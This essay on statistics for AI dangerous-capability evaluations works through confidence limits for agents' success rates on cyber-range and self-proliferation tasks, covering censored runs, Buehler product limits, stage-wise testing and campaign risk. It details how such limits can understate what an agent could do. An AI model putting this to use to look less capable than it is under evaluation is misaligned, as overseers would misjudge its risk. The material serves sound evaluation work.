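and Greenwood's formula gives a standard error of 0.176. The 7 no longer cancels everything it should, because seven runs entered the third block but only five count in its rate. If both censored runs would have failed with more tokens, the share of completions would have stayed at 0.3. If both would have finished, it would have been 0.5.

An analyst who prefers 0.42 to either extreme has to assume that the censored runs would have done as well from that point as the others. This is plausible when the interruption has nothing to do with the agent's progress. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes a run in a later AISI test that ended because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Leaving out such a run adds little bias. But a token limit stops the slowest runs, which may be slow because the agent is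 stuck, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate is then probably too high.

If the evaluator wants to know the chance of success within 100 million tokens, a run that reaches that limit has failed, and the binomial calculation is correct. The run is censored only if the evaluator wants to know what would happen with a larger token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget. They analysed five runs from each of five models on The Last Ones and found that three models, including Opus 4.6, were still making progress at the limit. The other two levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after completing few steps and the newer version of Mythos Preview after completing many.

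Some of AISI's runs also had different token limits. The April results for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex rest on 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only five beyond that. Counting the ten shorter runs as failures at 100 million tokens would underestimate the models. An analyst can instead estimate the chance of reaching a given step within each number of tokens, including the shorter runs up to 10 million tokens and excluding them after that. This introduces no bias if the evaluators chose which runs to extend without looking at their progress, but this kind of calculation cannot provide estimates beyond 100 million tokens.

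### From one model's failures to the next model

Opus 4.6 failed in all ten runs, which gives an exact one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.259 on its success rate. This limit is valid for that model on that network, with the same surrounding software and token budget. The model was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so its success rate could be higher with a larger budget.

Even under these conditions, the limit does not rule out a capable agent. The 32nd root of 0.259 is 0.959, so an agent could pass each step almost 96% of the time and still have a 5% chance of failing all ten runs. Halving its failure rate at every step, from about 4% to about 2%, would raise its chance of finishing a run from 26% to 51%.

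The upper limit for Opus 4.6 applies only to that model. The calculation treats the ten runs as a sample from one agent with a fixed success probability, and a new model has a different one. For the newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 completions in 10 runs give a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.304, which is above the upper limit for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had failed 3,000 runs out of 3,000, its upper limit would be 0.1%, but its successor's success rate would be just as unknown. AISI points out that later versions of the same model can also change an estimate, so even a named model may need to be retested after an update.

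Any conclusion about the next model depends on a forecast of how much models will improve, and that forecast can be wrong. AISI spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route of attack. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both newer models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The exact one-sided 95% lower limits on the success probability are 0.76 and 0.78. A configuration error gave both models extra access to the network, so these limits apply to an easier start than AISI had planned.

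## Two components tested separately: exact confidence limits for a product

When evaluators test each stage in its own runs, the stage rates no longer cancel, and a confidence limit for their product must combine several separate counts. Engineers met this problem long before AI evaluators did, because they often test the parts of a machine before they can test the whole. A series system works only if all its components work, so its reliability is the product of the component reliabilities. A parallel system fails only if all its components fail, so its failure probability is the product of the component failure probabilities, which are usually small.

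In 1957, Buehler studied the product of two probabilities, each estimated from its own binomial test. He remarked that many more or less reasonable intervals exist for this product. Once the analyst has ranked the possible results, however, only one rule gives the shortest one-sided intervals. Buehler published tables of 90% and 95% limits for cases where both probabilities are much smaller than 1. According to Lloyd and Kabaila's *Letter to the Editor* (2010), hardly anyone outside reliability engineering knew of the method for the next 40 years, and another statistician rediscovered it in 2010.

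### Buehler's construction

Exact confidence limits for a product are difficult to find because the product does not determine its factors. A product of 0.2 could come from 0.4 and 0.5 or from 0.2 and 1, and the same test results have different probabilities in the two cases. Buehler's solution, described below for a lower limit on the reliability of a series system, is to consider every pair.

The analyst first chooses an ordering statistic, a rule that ranks all possible results from the weakest to the strongest evidence of reliability. The plug-in estimate is a common choice. The analyst has to choose the rule before seeing the data. For every pair of possible true probabilities p₁ and p₂, the analyst then calculates

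G(p₁, p₂) = the probability of a result that ranks at least as high as the observed one

The analyst discards any pair for which G is α or less, because a result this good would be too unlikely under that pair. The lower limit is the smallest product p₁p₂ among the remaining pairs. With a single component, the same steps give the Clopper-Pearson limit.

For every true pair and every sample size, the probability that the limit is above the true product is at most α, without any approximation. The limit can be above the true product only if the analyst has discarded the true pair, since otherwise the true product is among those over which the minimum is taken. The results that lead to discarding the true pair are all at the top of the ranking, because G gets smaller as the observed result gets stronger. For the weakest of these results, G is the probability of that result and everything above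 it, which is the total probability of discarding the true pair. This G is at most α, because the result leads to discarding the pair.

The limit is also the highest that any rule can give while keeping the ranking and the guarantee. Suppose another rule never gives a lower limit for a stronger result, but gives a higher limit than Buehler's for some result. Then at least one pair that Buehler's method keeps for that result has a product below the new limit. If that pair is the true one, the new rule's limit is too high for this result and every stronger one. Together these results have a probability above α, so the new rule breaks the guarantee. Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, prove both properties for any system in which replacing a broken component never causes a failure. The limit is optimal only for its ranking, and a different ranking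 can give a much better or worse limit.

### Six successes out of six and eight out of eight

Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, works through a series system of two components. The first passed all six of its tests and the second all eight, and the analyst wants a 90% lower limit on the reliability of the system. No result can rank higher than this one, so G is simply its probability, p₁⁶p₂⁸. Because p₂ is at most 1,

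p₁⁶p₂⁸ ≤ (p₁p₂)⁶

A pair with G above 0.1 must therefore have a product above 0.1^(1/6), or 0.6813. The product approaches this value when the second component is perfect and the first has a reliability of about 0.6813. The limit depends only on the smaller number of tests, so the two additional tests of the other component do not change it.

The usual alternative is to calculate a limit for each component and multiply. To guarantee 90% confidence for the product, the Bonferroni method divides the permitted error of 10% equally, so each component gets a 95% limit. These limits, 0.607 and 0.688, multiply to 0.417. The result is much lower than Buehler's because it combines the worst plausible value for each component. If both components were that unreliable, each would pass all its tests with probability 0.05, and both would with probability 0.0025. Buehler's method excludes this pair because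 the joint probability is below 0.1.

The gap is wider when some tests fail. If the first component passes four of six tests and the second passes seven of eight, the Bonferroni product is 0.144 and the Buehler limit is 0.315 when results are ranked by the plug-in estimate. Multiplying two ordinary 90% limits gives 0.198, which is lower than the Buehler limit even though the usual argument guarantees only 81% confidence for that product.

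For these sample sizes, Li calculated the limit for each of the 63 possible pairs of counts and added up the probabilities of the pairs whose limit was at or below the true system reliability. With true component reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the limit is correct 94.1% of the time. With 0.8 and 0.9, or with 0.9 and 0.95, it is always correct, because the true system reliability is at least 0.72 and the limit is only 0.681 even when there are no failures. As with a single stage, the exact method is conservative for some systems because its guarantee has to hold for the least favourable pair of true reliabilities.

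### When the search stops too early

For a perfect record, algebra gives the limit. In most other cases, a computer has to search the square of possible pairs for the smallest product among those with G above α. Any such pair that an ordinary optimization program finds gives only an upper bound on that minimum. The program can miss a pair with a lower product, and the reported limit then makes the system look better than it is.

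Suppose that, after the perfect record, the program stops at the pair (0.85, 0.85). The pair qualifies, since 0.85¹⁴ is 0.103, and its product is 0.7225. Reporting this product as the lower limit overstates the limit by about 0.04. If the true reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the true product is 0.72, which is below the reported limit. The perfect record occurs with probability 0.8⁶ × 0.9⁸, or 11.3%, so the coverage is at most 88.7% instead of the nominal 90%. The program calculated G correctly, and the error comes only from the part of the square it did not search. Searching only pairs with equal reliabilities would not help much, because the smallest product among those that qualify is 0.7197.

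Li's remedy is to divide the square into rectangles and calculate a bound for each. Both the product and G increase when either component becomes more reliable, so within a rectangle the product is smallest at the lower left corner and G is largest at the upper right. If G is below α even at the upper right corner, no pair in the rectangle qualifies, so the program can delete the rectangle. The program reports either the smallest lower-left product among the rectangles that could still contain a better pair or the product for the best qualifying pair found so far, whichever is lower. This number never exceeds the true Buehler limit, however early the program stops, and further subdivision can only raise it towards the limit.

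Getting within 0.00001 of the exact limit took 184 subdivisions for the perfect record. For the record with three failures, it took 2,904 subdivisions and about 0.3 seconds. Li also tried three methods that first look for promising pairs by random sampling, but they slowed the calculation without reducing the number of subdivisions. All these tests had one or two components, and Li names the number of components as the main unsolved difficulty.

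### Upper limits on a small chance of success

A safety evaluation needs an upper limit, so the evaluator reverses the construction. They calculate the probability of a result that ranks *at most* as high as the observed one, keep every pair for which this probability is above α, and report the largest product. The same proofs apply, but an incomplete search can now make the reported limit too low, which understates how capable the agent could be given the data.

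In the earlier example, an agent passes one stage in three runs out of ten and another in seven out of ten. The two separate 95% upper limits multiply to 0.55, and the Bonferroni product is 0.61. If the evaluator ranks results by the plug-in estimate, the 95% Buehler limit is 0.507. The least favourable case is an agent that always passes one of the stages. With ten successes at that stage and two at the other, the product of the success counts is 20, which ranks below the observed 21. With three at the other, it is 30, which ranks above. The limit is therefore the same as for a single stage with two successes in ten runs.

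The same ranking works badly when counts are close to zero. Suppose the agent passes each of two stages once in ten runs, so the plug-in estimate is 0.01. Any result with zero successes at either stage has an estimate of zero and ranks below this one, even if the agent passed the other stage every time. An agent that always passes the second stage and passes the first with probability 0.259 would have no successes at the first stage in 5% of tests. The Buehler limit is therefore 0.259, well above the 0.155 from multiplying the separate limits.

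A second report, Harris and Soms's *Optimal Upper Confidence Limits for Products of Poisson Parameters* (1980), avoids this by adding a constant such as 1.1 to each count before multiplying, so a zero at one stage no longer makes the whole product zero. With this ranking, the results that rank no higher than one success at each stage are exactly those with at most two successes in total. The least favourable agent has equal stage probabilities, which makes the test equivalent to 20 runs with a single success rate. Two successes in 20 runs give a 95% upper limit of 0.283 for that rate, and the limit for the product is its square, 0.080. Both 0.080 and 0.259 are exact Buehler limits for the same data, and they differ by a factor of about three only because of the ranking. The ranking also matters for records without any successes.

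An evaluator who calculates both limits and reports the smaller one loses the guarantee, since either could be wrong in 5% of tests. Li points out that the evaluator can divide the permitted error among several rankings chosen in advance, for example 2.5% for each of two, and then report the best limit. The evaluator can also pick the best of several computer searches for the same ranking without dividing the error, if each search gives a certified bound.

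Lloyd and Kabaila describe a further trade-off. Ranking results by an estimate of the product usually gives limits that are wider than necessary in large samples. Ranking them by an approximate confidence limit avoids this, but the ranking then changes with the confidence level, and a 99% upper limit can be lower than the 95% limit from the same data. Buehler ranked results by the product of the separate upper limits. Harris and Soms compared this ranking with their own for two-component systems with up to five failures each and found that the two gave practically equal limits.

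Hwang (1971), in *Interval Estimation of Functions of Bernoulli Parameters with Reliability and Biomedical Applications*, avoids the ranking by using a different test design. The evaluator tests each component until it has failed a fixed number of times and counts the successes before that. Given the difference between the two success counts, the distribution of either count depends only on the product p₁p₂, so the evaluator can find an exact limit without searching over pairs. The evaluator has to plan this in advance, and the method does not apply to a test that stopped after ten runs.

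### The approximations

Most analysts use simpler methods, such as the normal interval on the log scale described earlier. Aho (2015) derives this interval for ecological data in *Derivation of a Confidence Interval for π1c × π2*. According to the documentation of his software, *ci.impt*, the interval performs poorly when the sample sizes are unequal. For one success in ten at each stage, it gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.091.

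When a stage has no successes, an analyst can get an interval by adding a small number to every count of successes and failures, but the limit then depends on that number. If two stages each have no successes in ten runs, adding 0.5 to every count gives an upper limit of 0.051, and adding 0.1 gives 0.145. The smaller addition gives the higher limit because the estimated variance grows faster than the estimate shrinks.

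Madansky (1965) used likelihood ratios in *Approximate Confidence Limits for the Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems*. To test a proposed product, the analyst finds the highest probability of the observed data under any pair of component probabilities, then divides it by the highest probability under pairs with that product. The analyst rejects the product if twice the logarithm of this ratio exceeds a value from the chi-square distribution (2.71 for a one-sided 95% limit). Myhre and Saunders (1968), in *On Confidence Limits for the Reliability of Systems*, extended the method to any system whose reliability increases with that of its components. Likelihood-ratio limits exist even when counts are zero, but the chi-square distribution is only correct for large samples.

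The parametric bootstrap simulates new test results as if the observed rates were the true ones. In its simplest form, the 95% upper limit is the 95th percentile of the simulated products. *Resampling Approach to the Estimation of Reliability Systems* (Fioshin and Fioshina, 2013) recommends resampling, a related technique, for complex systems and small samples. But if a stage had no successes in the real test, it has none in any bootstrap simulation, so the upper limit is zero.

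Some approximations come close to the exact limits when the data contain enough successes and failures. For series systems, the Lindstrom-Madden method multiplies the plug-in reliability by the smallest sample size and treats the result, which may be a fraction, as the number of successes in a single test. Harris and Soms prove that, for several common rankings, the resulting lower limit never exceeds the exact one. For two components that fail three and two times in ten tests each, their bounds place the exact 95% lower limit between 0.27 and 0.30. *Approximately Optimum Confidence Bounds on Series- and Parallel-system Reliability* (Mann, 1974) reports an approximation that agrees with the published optimum limits to about one unit in the second significant figure.

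Harris and Soms also compare their upper limits with older limits for three components that failed two, three and five times in large samples. The exact 90% limit for the product of the three expected counts is 135.5, and the likelihood-ratio limit is 133, about 2% lower. With 100 tests of each component, these limits correspond to system failure probabilities of about 1.36 and 1.33 in 10,000.

### How often each limit is right

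Few published studies examine coverage for these products, but two stages with ten runs each have only 121 possible results, so coverage can be calculated exactly. For given true stage probabilities, a method's coverage is the total probability of the results for which its upper limit is at or above the true product. The table gives the coverage of 95% upper limits in two cases, counting a result as a miss if the method gives no limit.

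| Method | Upper limit after one success at each stage | Coverage if both stage probabilities are 0.1 | Coverage if both are 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buehler, 1.1 added to each count | 0.080 | 100% | 96.5% |
| Buehler, ranked by plug-in estimate | 0.259 | 100% | 100% |
| Product of separate 95% limits | 0.155 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Bonferroni product | 0.198 | 100% | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.060 | 87.8% | 93.0% |
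| Normal interval on the log scale | 0.091 | 42.4% | 94.4% |
| Parametric bootstrap | 0.040 | 42.4% | 87.3% |

When both stage probabilities are 0.3, the log-scale interval's coverage is close to the nominal level, and most of the other intervals are not far off. When both are 0.1, in 57.6% of tests at least one stage has no successes. In those tests the log-scale interval does not exist and the bootstrap gives a limit of zero, so both methods fail. Running more simulations does not improve the bootstrap, because they all use the observed rate of zero.

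The likelihood-ratio method fails less often, but without any visible sign. It is least reliable when successes are rare, which is the case safety evaluators care about most. After no successes at either stage, it gives an upper limit of 0.0043, less than a quarter of the Buehler limit of 0.0194. If both stage probabilities are 0.1, the true product is 0.01, and 12.2% of tests end with no successes and so give a limit below it. If both are 0.066, the true product is just above 0.0043 and tests with no successes are more common, so the coverage falls to 74.5%.

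Multiplying separate 95% limits is conservative in both cases, but two cases do not prove that the coverage is at least 95% everywhere. The Bonferroni product guarantees at least 95% coverage, but after one success at each stage it is 2.5 times the better Buehler limit.

All these calculations assume that every run at a stage has the same success probability, but an evaluator may vary the prompt or the starting state between runs. In *Confidence Intervals for Average Success Probabilities*, Mattner and Tasto (2014) show that if the probabilities differ but the runs remain independent, the exact one-sided (Clopper-Pearson) limits for a single stage are not always valid for the average probability, contrary to several earlier claims. At the 95% level, however, the coverage never falls below 94.8%, and an upper limit is affected only when exactly one run fails. For a stage with few successes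 in ten runs, the upper limit is therefore still correct for the average over the runs, although it does not bound the success rate under the most favourable prompt.

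## Forty failures at four stages: what a record without successes supports

The 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues included self-proliferation tasks, which test skills a model would need to spread and support itself without human help. For one task, "Implement paper", the researchers defined four stages and ran the agent ten times at each. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each failed all forty runs, leaving an all-zero record. From these forty failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated a one-sided 97.5% credible limit, using a uniform prior on each stage probability, and reported that a full run would succeed less than once in 2,700 attempts.

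The plug-in estimate for this record is zero, which cannot serve as an upper limit. For example, an agent that passes each stage with probability 0.05 completes the task once in 160,000 attempts on average, and it would fail all forty runs in 13% of tests. Nominal 97.5% upper confidence limits for this record range from about 1 in 3 to about 1 in 16,600.

### Limits built from single stages

When records are ranked by the plug-in estimate, Buehler's method gives forty failures the same limit as a record with no successes at one stage and ten out of ten at the other three, because both estimates are zero. An agent that always passes three stages and passes the fourth with probability 0.308 has no successes at the fourth in 2.5% of tests. The upper limit is therefore 0.308, the same as for ten failures at a single stage, and the other thirty failures do not lower it.

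With the Bonferroni method, each stage has a limit of 0.398, and the four limits multiply to 0.025, or 1 in 40.

Multiplying the ordinary 97.5% limits of 0.308 gives 0.0091, or about 1 in 110, but guarantees only 0.975⁴, or 90.4%, confidence. The actual coverage seems to be higher. The method never gives a limit below 1 in 110, so the limit always holds for an agent that succeeds less often than that. If all four stage probabilities are 0.5, the limit falls below the true product in fewer than one test in 1,000. Coverage is lower for an agent that always passes three of the stages, because the product then reduces to the exact limit for the remaining stage, but it is still at least 97.5%. Simulations could add more cases, but they could not prove that no combination of stage probabilities has lower coverage.

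### The joint likelihood region

If an agent had a 0.308 probability of success at every stage, which is the assumption behind multiplying the separate limits, it would fail all forty runs in only one test in 2.6 million.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead use the probability of the whole record. For stage probabilities p₁ to p₄, all forty runs fail with probability

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10

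The joint likelihood region contains every combination for which this probability is at least 2.5%. The upper limit is the largest product p₁p₂p₃p₄ in the region.

The largest product occurs when all four stage probabilities are equal. To see why, take two stages and write q₁ and q₂ for their failure probabilities. Their success probabilities multiply to 1 − (q₁ + q₂) + q₁q₂. If q₁q₂ stays fixed, so does the probability of the record, and the product of the success probabilities is largest when q₁ + q₂ is smallest, which happens when q₁ and q₂ are equal. The same argument works for every pair of stages. It remains to solve (1 − p)^40 = 1/40:

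p = 1 − 40^(−1/40) = 0.0881

With no successes in 40 runs and an error rate of 1 in 40, the upper limit on the success probability of each stage is 0.0881. The fourth power of 0.0881 is 0.00006, so the limit for the full task is about 1 in 16,600.

In its original form, this rule gives a limit only if every run fails. It can therefore be wrong only if the true combination lies outside the region and all forty runs still fail. By the definition of the region, that happens in less than 2.5% of tests. The evaluator must fix the number of runs at each stage in advance.

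An evaluator can get the same limit from a ranking that also gives useful limits for records with successes. After forty failures, the Buehler limit is 1 in 16,600 under any ranking that places the all-zero record alone at the bottom. The Harris and Soms ranking, which adds 1.1 to each count before multiplying, does this. It gives a limit of about 1 in 3,300 after a single success in the forty runs, and about 1 in 1,200 after one success at each of two stages. In both cases, the least favourable agent again has four equal stage probabilities.

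| Method | 97.5% upper limit after ten failures at each of four stages |
|---|---|
| Buehler, ranked by plug-in estimate | 1 in 3.2 |
| Bonferroni product | 1 in 40 |
| Product of separate limits (90.4% guaranteed) | 1 in 110 |
| Published credible limit | below 1 in 2,700 |
| Joint likelihood region, or Buehler with 1.1 added to each count | 1 in 16,600 |

### Why the credible limit is higher

For ten failures at a single stage, the 97.5% confidence limit is 0.308 and the credible limit under a uniform prior is 0.285. With four stages, the confidence limit from the joint region is instead about one-sixth of the credible limit.

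The confidence method discards a combination of stage probabilities if the probability of forty failures under it is less than 2.5%. The Bayesian method leaves a little weight on each combination that fits the data poorly, and with four stages there are so many of these that their weights add up. The posterior places 42% of its probability outside the joint likelihood region, compared with 1.7% for a single stage tested ten times. More than half of that 42% is on combinations whose product is still small, for instance because one stage probability is high and another is close to zero. The rest, about 17% of the posterior, is on combinations whose product is above 1 in 16,600.

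An analyst who accepts the uniform priors therefore cannot be 97.5% sure that the success rate is below 1 in 16,600. The confidence limit is still correct, because its error rate does not depend on a prior.

### One empty stage among successes

An agent may also fail every run at one stage but succeed in some runs at others. Suppose it has 10, 7, 0 and 2 successes in ten runs at each of four stages. The plug-in estimate is again zero, and the joint likelihood rule gives no limit because some runs succeeded. Ranking by the plug-in estimate gives a limit of 0.308, the same as for forty failures. The Bonferroni product is 0.243, and the product of the separate 97.5% limits is 0.160.

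One repair is to add a small number, called a pseudo-count, to every count of successes and failures. As with the intervals for two stages, the result depends heavily on that number:

| Added to successes and to failures at each stage | Estimate for 10, 7, 0 and 2 successes | Estimate for forty failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 719 | 1 in 108 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 149 | 1 in 234,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 20,700 |

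The estimate is roughly proportional to the pseudo-count when one stage is empty, but closer to proportional to its fourth power when four are, so the estimates for forty failures differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Adding a pseudo-count is equivalent to using a Beta prior with both parameters equal to that number, and the estimates are posterior means. Højmark and colleagues point out that the plug-in product corresponds to parameters of zero. None of these estimates is an upper limit. Even the highest one for the mixed record, 1 in 79, is less than a tenth of the product of the separate limits.

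A second repair replaces the zero with that stage's upper limit and keeps the other observed rates. For the mixed record this gives 1 × 0.7 × 0.308 × 0.2 = 0.043. Some of the other rates could be too low, so the result has no stated confidence level. The method is also inconsistent, because one success at the third stage would have lowered the estimate of the agent's ability. The analyst would then have used the observed rate of 0.1, and the result would have been 0.014, about two thirds lower.

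More runs at the stage with no successes provide evidence, but slowly. If the evaluator adds thirty runs at the third stage and all of them fail, the Bonferroni product falls from 0.243 to 0.073. To bring it below 1 in 1,000, the agent would have to fail about 3,100 times in a row at that stage. Because the agent often passes the other stages, almost all the evidence for a low success rate has to come from the third. The test plan should state in advance when the evaluator will add runs and how they will calculate the limit if one of these runs succeeds.

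*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a longer post on the work of Højmark and colleagues, describes what Phuong and colleagues do when an agent never succeeds at a stage. They first let an expert help the agent. If it still fails, they calculate the probability that the model would produce a human-written solution word for word. This probability is above zero, but it is only a lower bound on the success rate, and a safety claim needs an upper bound. It may be many orders of magnitude below the true rate because it covers only one of many possible solutions.

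### How finer division lowers the limit

If all four stages were empty, twenty failures, five at each stage, would be enough for a 97.5% limit below 1 in 1,000. The joint likelihood limit for N failures divided equally among k stages is

upper limit = (1 − α^(1/N))^k

which is close to (ln(1/α)/N)^k when N is large. The total number of failures determines the size of each factor, and the number of stages determines how many factors there are. Dividing the same number of failures among more stages therefore always lowers the limit.

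At 95% confidence, sixteen failures, four at each of four stages, give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,180 on the overall success rate. This is enough to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, which would take 2,995 failures to establish from full runs. One failure at each of ten stages gives a limit of about 1 in 740,000, which would take about 2.2 million failed full runs to match.

The next table divides forty failures among different numbers of stages, again at 97.5%.

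| Stages | Failures at each | Buehler, ranked by plug-in estimate | Product of separate limits | Joint likelihood region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 in 5.9 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 129 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 3.2 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 16,600 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 in 1.9 | 1 in 182 | 1 in 276 million |
| 10 | 4 | 1 in 1.7 | 1 in 159 | 1 in 36 billion |
| 40 | 1 | 1 in 1.03 | 1 in 2.8 | below 1 in 10⁴² |

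With ranking by the plug-in estimate, dividing the process into more stages raises the limit, because the limit depends on the runs at a single stage and each stage has fewer of them. The product of separate limits falls at first and then rises. Only the joint limit keeps falling. In the last row it implies less than one success in 10⁴² attempts, which no one would accept as proven by forty failed runs of a computer program.

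Adding stages lowers the limit for a full run more than adding runs at each stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues vary the two separately, starting from ten failures at each of four stages. Calculated from their stage probabilities, the limit falls from 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 242,000 when the runs at every stage are doubled. Adding two stages instead, with ten runs at each, takes only twenty more runs and lowers the limit to about 1 in 22 million.

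Finer division has a much smaller effect on the precision of the plug-in estimate. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* simulated different numbers of stages while keeping the overall success rate fixed. Dividing the task into two stages achieved most of the reduction in variance, and eight stages reduced it nearly as much as sixteen. An evaluator therefore has little reason to use dozens of stages to improve the estimate, but a strong incentive to use them to get a low upper limit.

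The evaluator cannot get the lower limit by relabelling runs after the test, because a run that starts at the beginning of a stage and fails in its first half provides no evidence about the second half. Each additional stage needs its own prepared start and its own failed runs.

### The assumptions that carry the gain

Forty failures alone do not support a limit of 1 in 16,600. Suppose one agent passes each stage with probability 0.0881, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt, so it completes the task once in 16,600 attempts. Another agent finds a strategy that works at every stage in 8.81% of fresh attempts and passes no stage in the rest, so it completes the task about once in 11 attempts. If every test run is a fresh attempt, each agent has the same 2.5% chance of failing all forty, so no analysis of the record can distinguish them, even though their success rates differ by a factor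 of almost 1,500. To rule out the second agent, the evaluator needs the transport assumption to hold whatever has happened earlier in the attempt.

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) shows what an evaluator can still conclude without any assumption about dependence. The paper concerns safety software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Some of these systems have several components and fail only if all of them fail at once. A task that an agent completes only by passing every stage has the same structure, with stage successes in place of component failures. Software components may fail on the same inputs, for example because their programmers worked from the same faulty specification. In the worst case they always fail together, so a test of one component provides as much evidence as a test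 of the whole system, and only the total number of tests matters, however the evaluator divides them.

Forty failed stage runs therefore give a limit of 1 − 40^(−1/40), or about 1 in 11, the same as forty failed full runs. Dividing the task into stages does not lower the limit without an assumption about dependence. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) likewise warns that multiplying the failure rates of redundant AI components underestimates the chance of a joint failure if the failures tend to occur together.

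The joint limit also assumes only one route to success. Bishop and Povyakalo's method can handle several, and the limit is then approximately ln(1/α) divided by the number of tests on the least-tested route, counting all the stages on it. If the agent could use an untested route, this number is zero and the limit is 1, however many failures there are on other routes.

To get the lowest possible limit, the evaluator must divide the tests so that no route gets too few. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, find the best division by linear programming. In one of their examples, a five-component system fails if the fifth component fails or if certain groups of the others fail together. The best plan gives 40% of the tests to the fifth component, 20% each to three others and none to the remaining one, so with 20,000 tests,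 every combination that can bring down the system gets at least 8,000. Similarly, an evaluator who knows of a one-stage shortcut through a task would have to test it as often as all the stages of the longer route combined.

The calculation also treats the forty runs as independent. If a broken tool or a misleading prepared start made all ten runs at a stage fail together, those ten failures would count as one. If this happened at all four stages, the joint limit would be 0.13, or about 1 in 8.

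Dividing a task into more stages makes the estimate depend more heavily on all these assumptions. A task with forty stages needs 39 prepared starts, and any one of them could be harder for the agent than the situation it would reach by itself. Narrow stages are also easier for an agent to skip or complete in a different order.

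## How many attempts the same forty failures cover

The limit of 1 in 16,600 from forty failures applies to a single full run. An agent that fails can usually try again, so the risk that matters is often the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a series of attempts at the same task within a fixed budget a campaign, and they calculate how long a campaign a record with no successes can cover. Their paper is an October 2026 preprint, and nobody seems to have published a response to it yet.

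The number of attempts that the same forty failures cover depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails. An intruder who is discovered and locked out has to start again, but an agent that has opened an account at one stage will usually still have it after failing at the next.

### What a failure erases

In the model, the agent has to pass k stages in order and can make at most B stage attempts, including failed ones. After a failure, the agent returns to its latest checkpoint, a point where the task saves progress. If the task has no checkpoints, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, which the paper calls full reset. If there is a checkpoint after every stage, a failure uses up an attempt but loses no progress, which is full retention. Similarly, when an error interrupts a run in AISI's evaluation software, a retry continues from the last saved checkpoint, or from the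 beginning if there is none.

Suppose the agent passes every stage with the same small probability p. Under full reset, it needs k successes in a row. With four stages and six attempts, the successful row can occupy attempts 1 to 4, 2 to 5 or 3 to 6. In general there are B − k + 1 possible positions, and the agent succeeds at all k attempts in any one of them with probability p^k. For a large budget, the campaign risk is therefore approximately

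B × p^k

as long as this number is small. Under full retention, the k successes can fall anywhere among the attempts. Six attempts give 15 ways to place four successes, and B attempts give about B^k/k! ways when B is much larger than k. The campaign risk is then approximately

(Bp)^k / k!

as long as Bp is small. With four stages, a stage probability of 0.001 and 100 attempts, the first formula gives 1 in 10 billion and the second gives 1 in 240,000.

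### The counting argument

These formulas are approximations for an agent whose success probability never changes. The paper also proves an upper bound that holds for any budget and for agents that change their approach during the campaign. Write a for the number of segments into which the checkpoints divide the task, and C(m, a) for the number of ways to choose a items from m. Then

campaign risk ≤ C(B − k + a, a) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

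To finish the task, the agent must at some point pass through each segment without a failure, so the k attempts that complete the segments must all succeed. If the success probability at stage i never exceeds pᵢ, whatever happened earlier in the campaign, the probability that all k succeed is at most p₁p₂…p_k.

The agent needs k attempts for the successful passes and has B − k to spare. A pattern is a way of dividing the spare attempts among the a segments, with some perhaps left over at the end, so there are C(B − k + a, a) patterns. Adding up the patterns' probabilities gives an upper bound even if the attempts depend on each other. The bound therefore still holds if the agent learns, acts at random, takes advice from a user or stops early, provided that the caps hold throughout.

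The approximations use the counts for one segment, B − k + 1, and for k segments, C(B, k).

### 169 attempts or ten

The 97.5% limit on the product of the stage probabilities is 1 in 16,600, so the counting bound allows at most 166 patterns at an accepted campaign risk of 1 in 100. Under full reset, B stage attempts contain B − 3 patterns, so the forty failures cover 169 attempts. Under full retention, nine attempts contain 126 patterns and ten contain 210, so the counting bound covers only nine attempts.

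The bound is slightly too conservative here because it leaves out the failures that have to occur at the other attempts. An exact calculation allows ten attempts. The least favourable agent, with a success probability of 0.0881 at every stage, finishes within ten attempts 0.8% of the time and within eleven 1.2% of the time.

Under full reset, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raise the figure from 169 to 185 attempts with a computer-assisted proof. Their program divides the joint likelihood region into about 1.28 million boxes and bounds the risk in each from its upper corner, much as Li's method does with rectangles. A separate program then rechecks every box. This rule can't allow a larger budget, because an agent with equal stage probabilities exceeds the accepted risk at 186 attempts.

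The improvement probably comes from the attempts that failed passes use up. The counting bound treats almost every attempt as a possible start of the successful row, but a new pass can start only when the previous one has ended. At a stage probability of 0.0881, a pass takes 1.097 attempts on average, which is close to the ratio of 185 to 169, 1.095. This also explains why equal stage probabilities are not quite the worst case. An agent with about 8.3% at the first stage and 9% at the others has a slightly higher risk because more of its failures come at the first stage, where they use up the fewest attempts.

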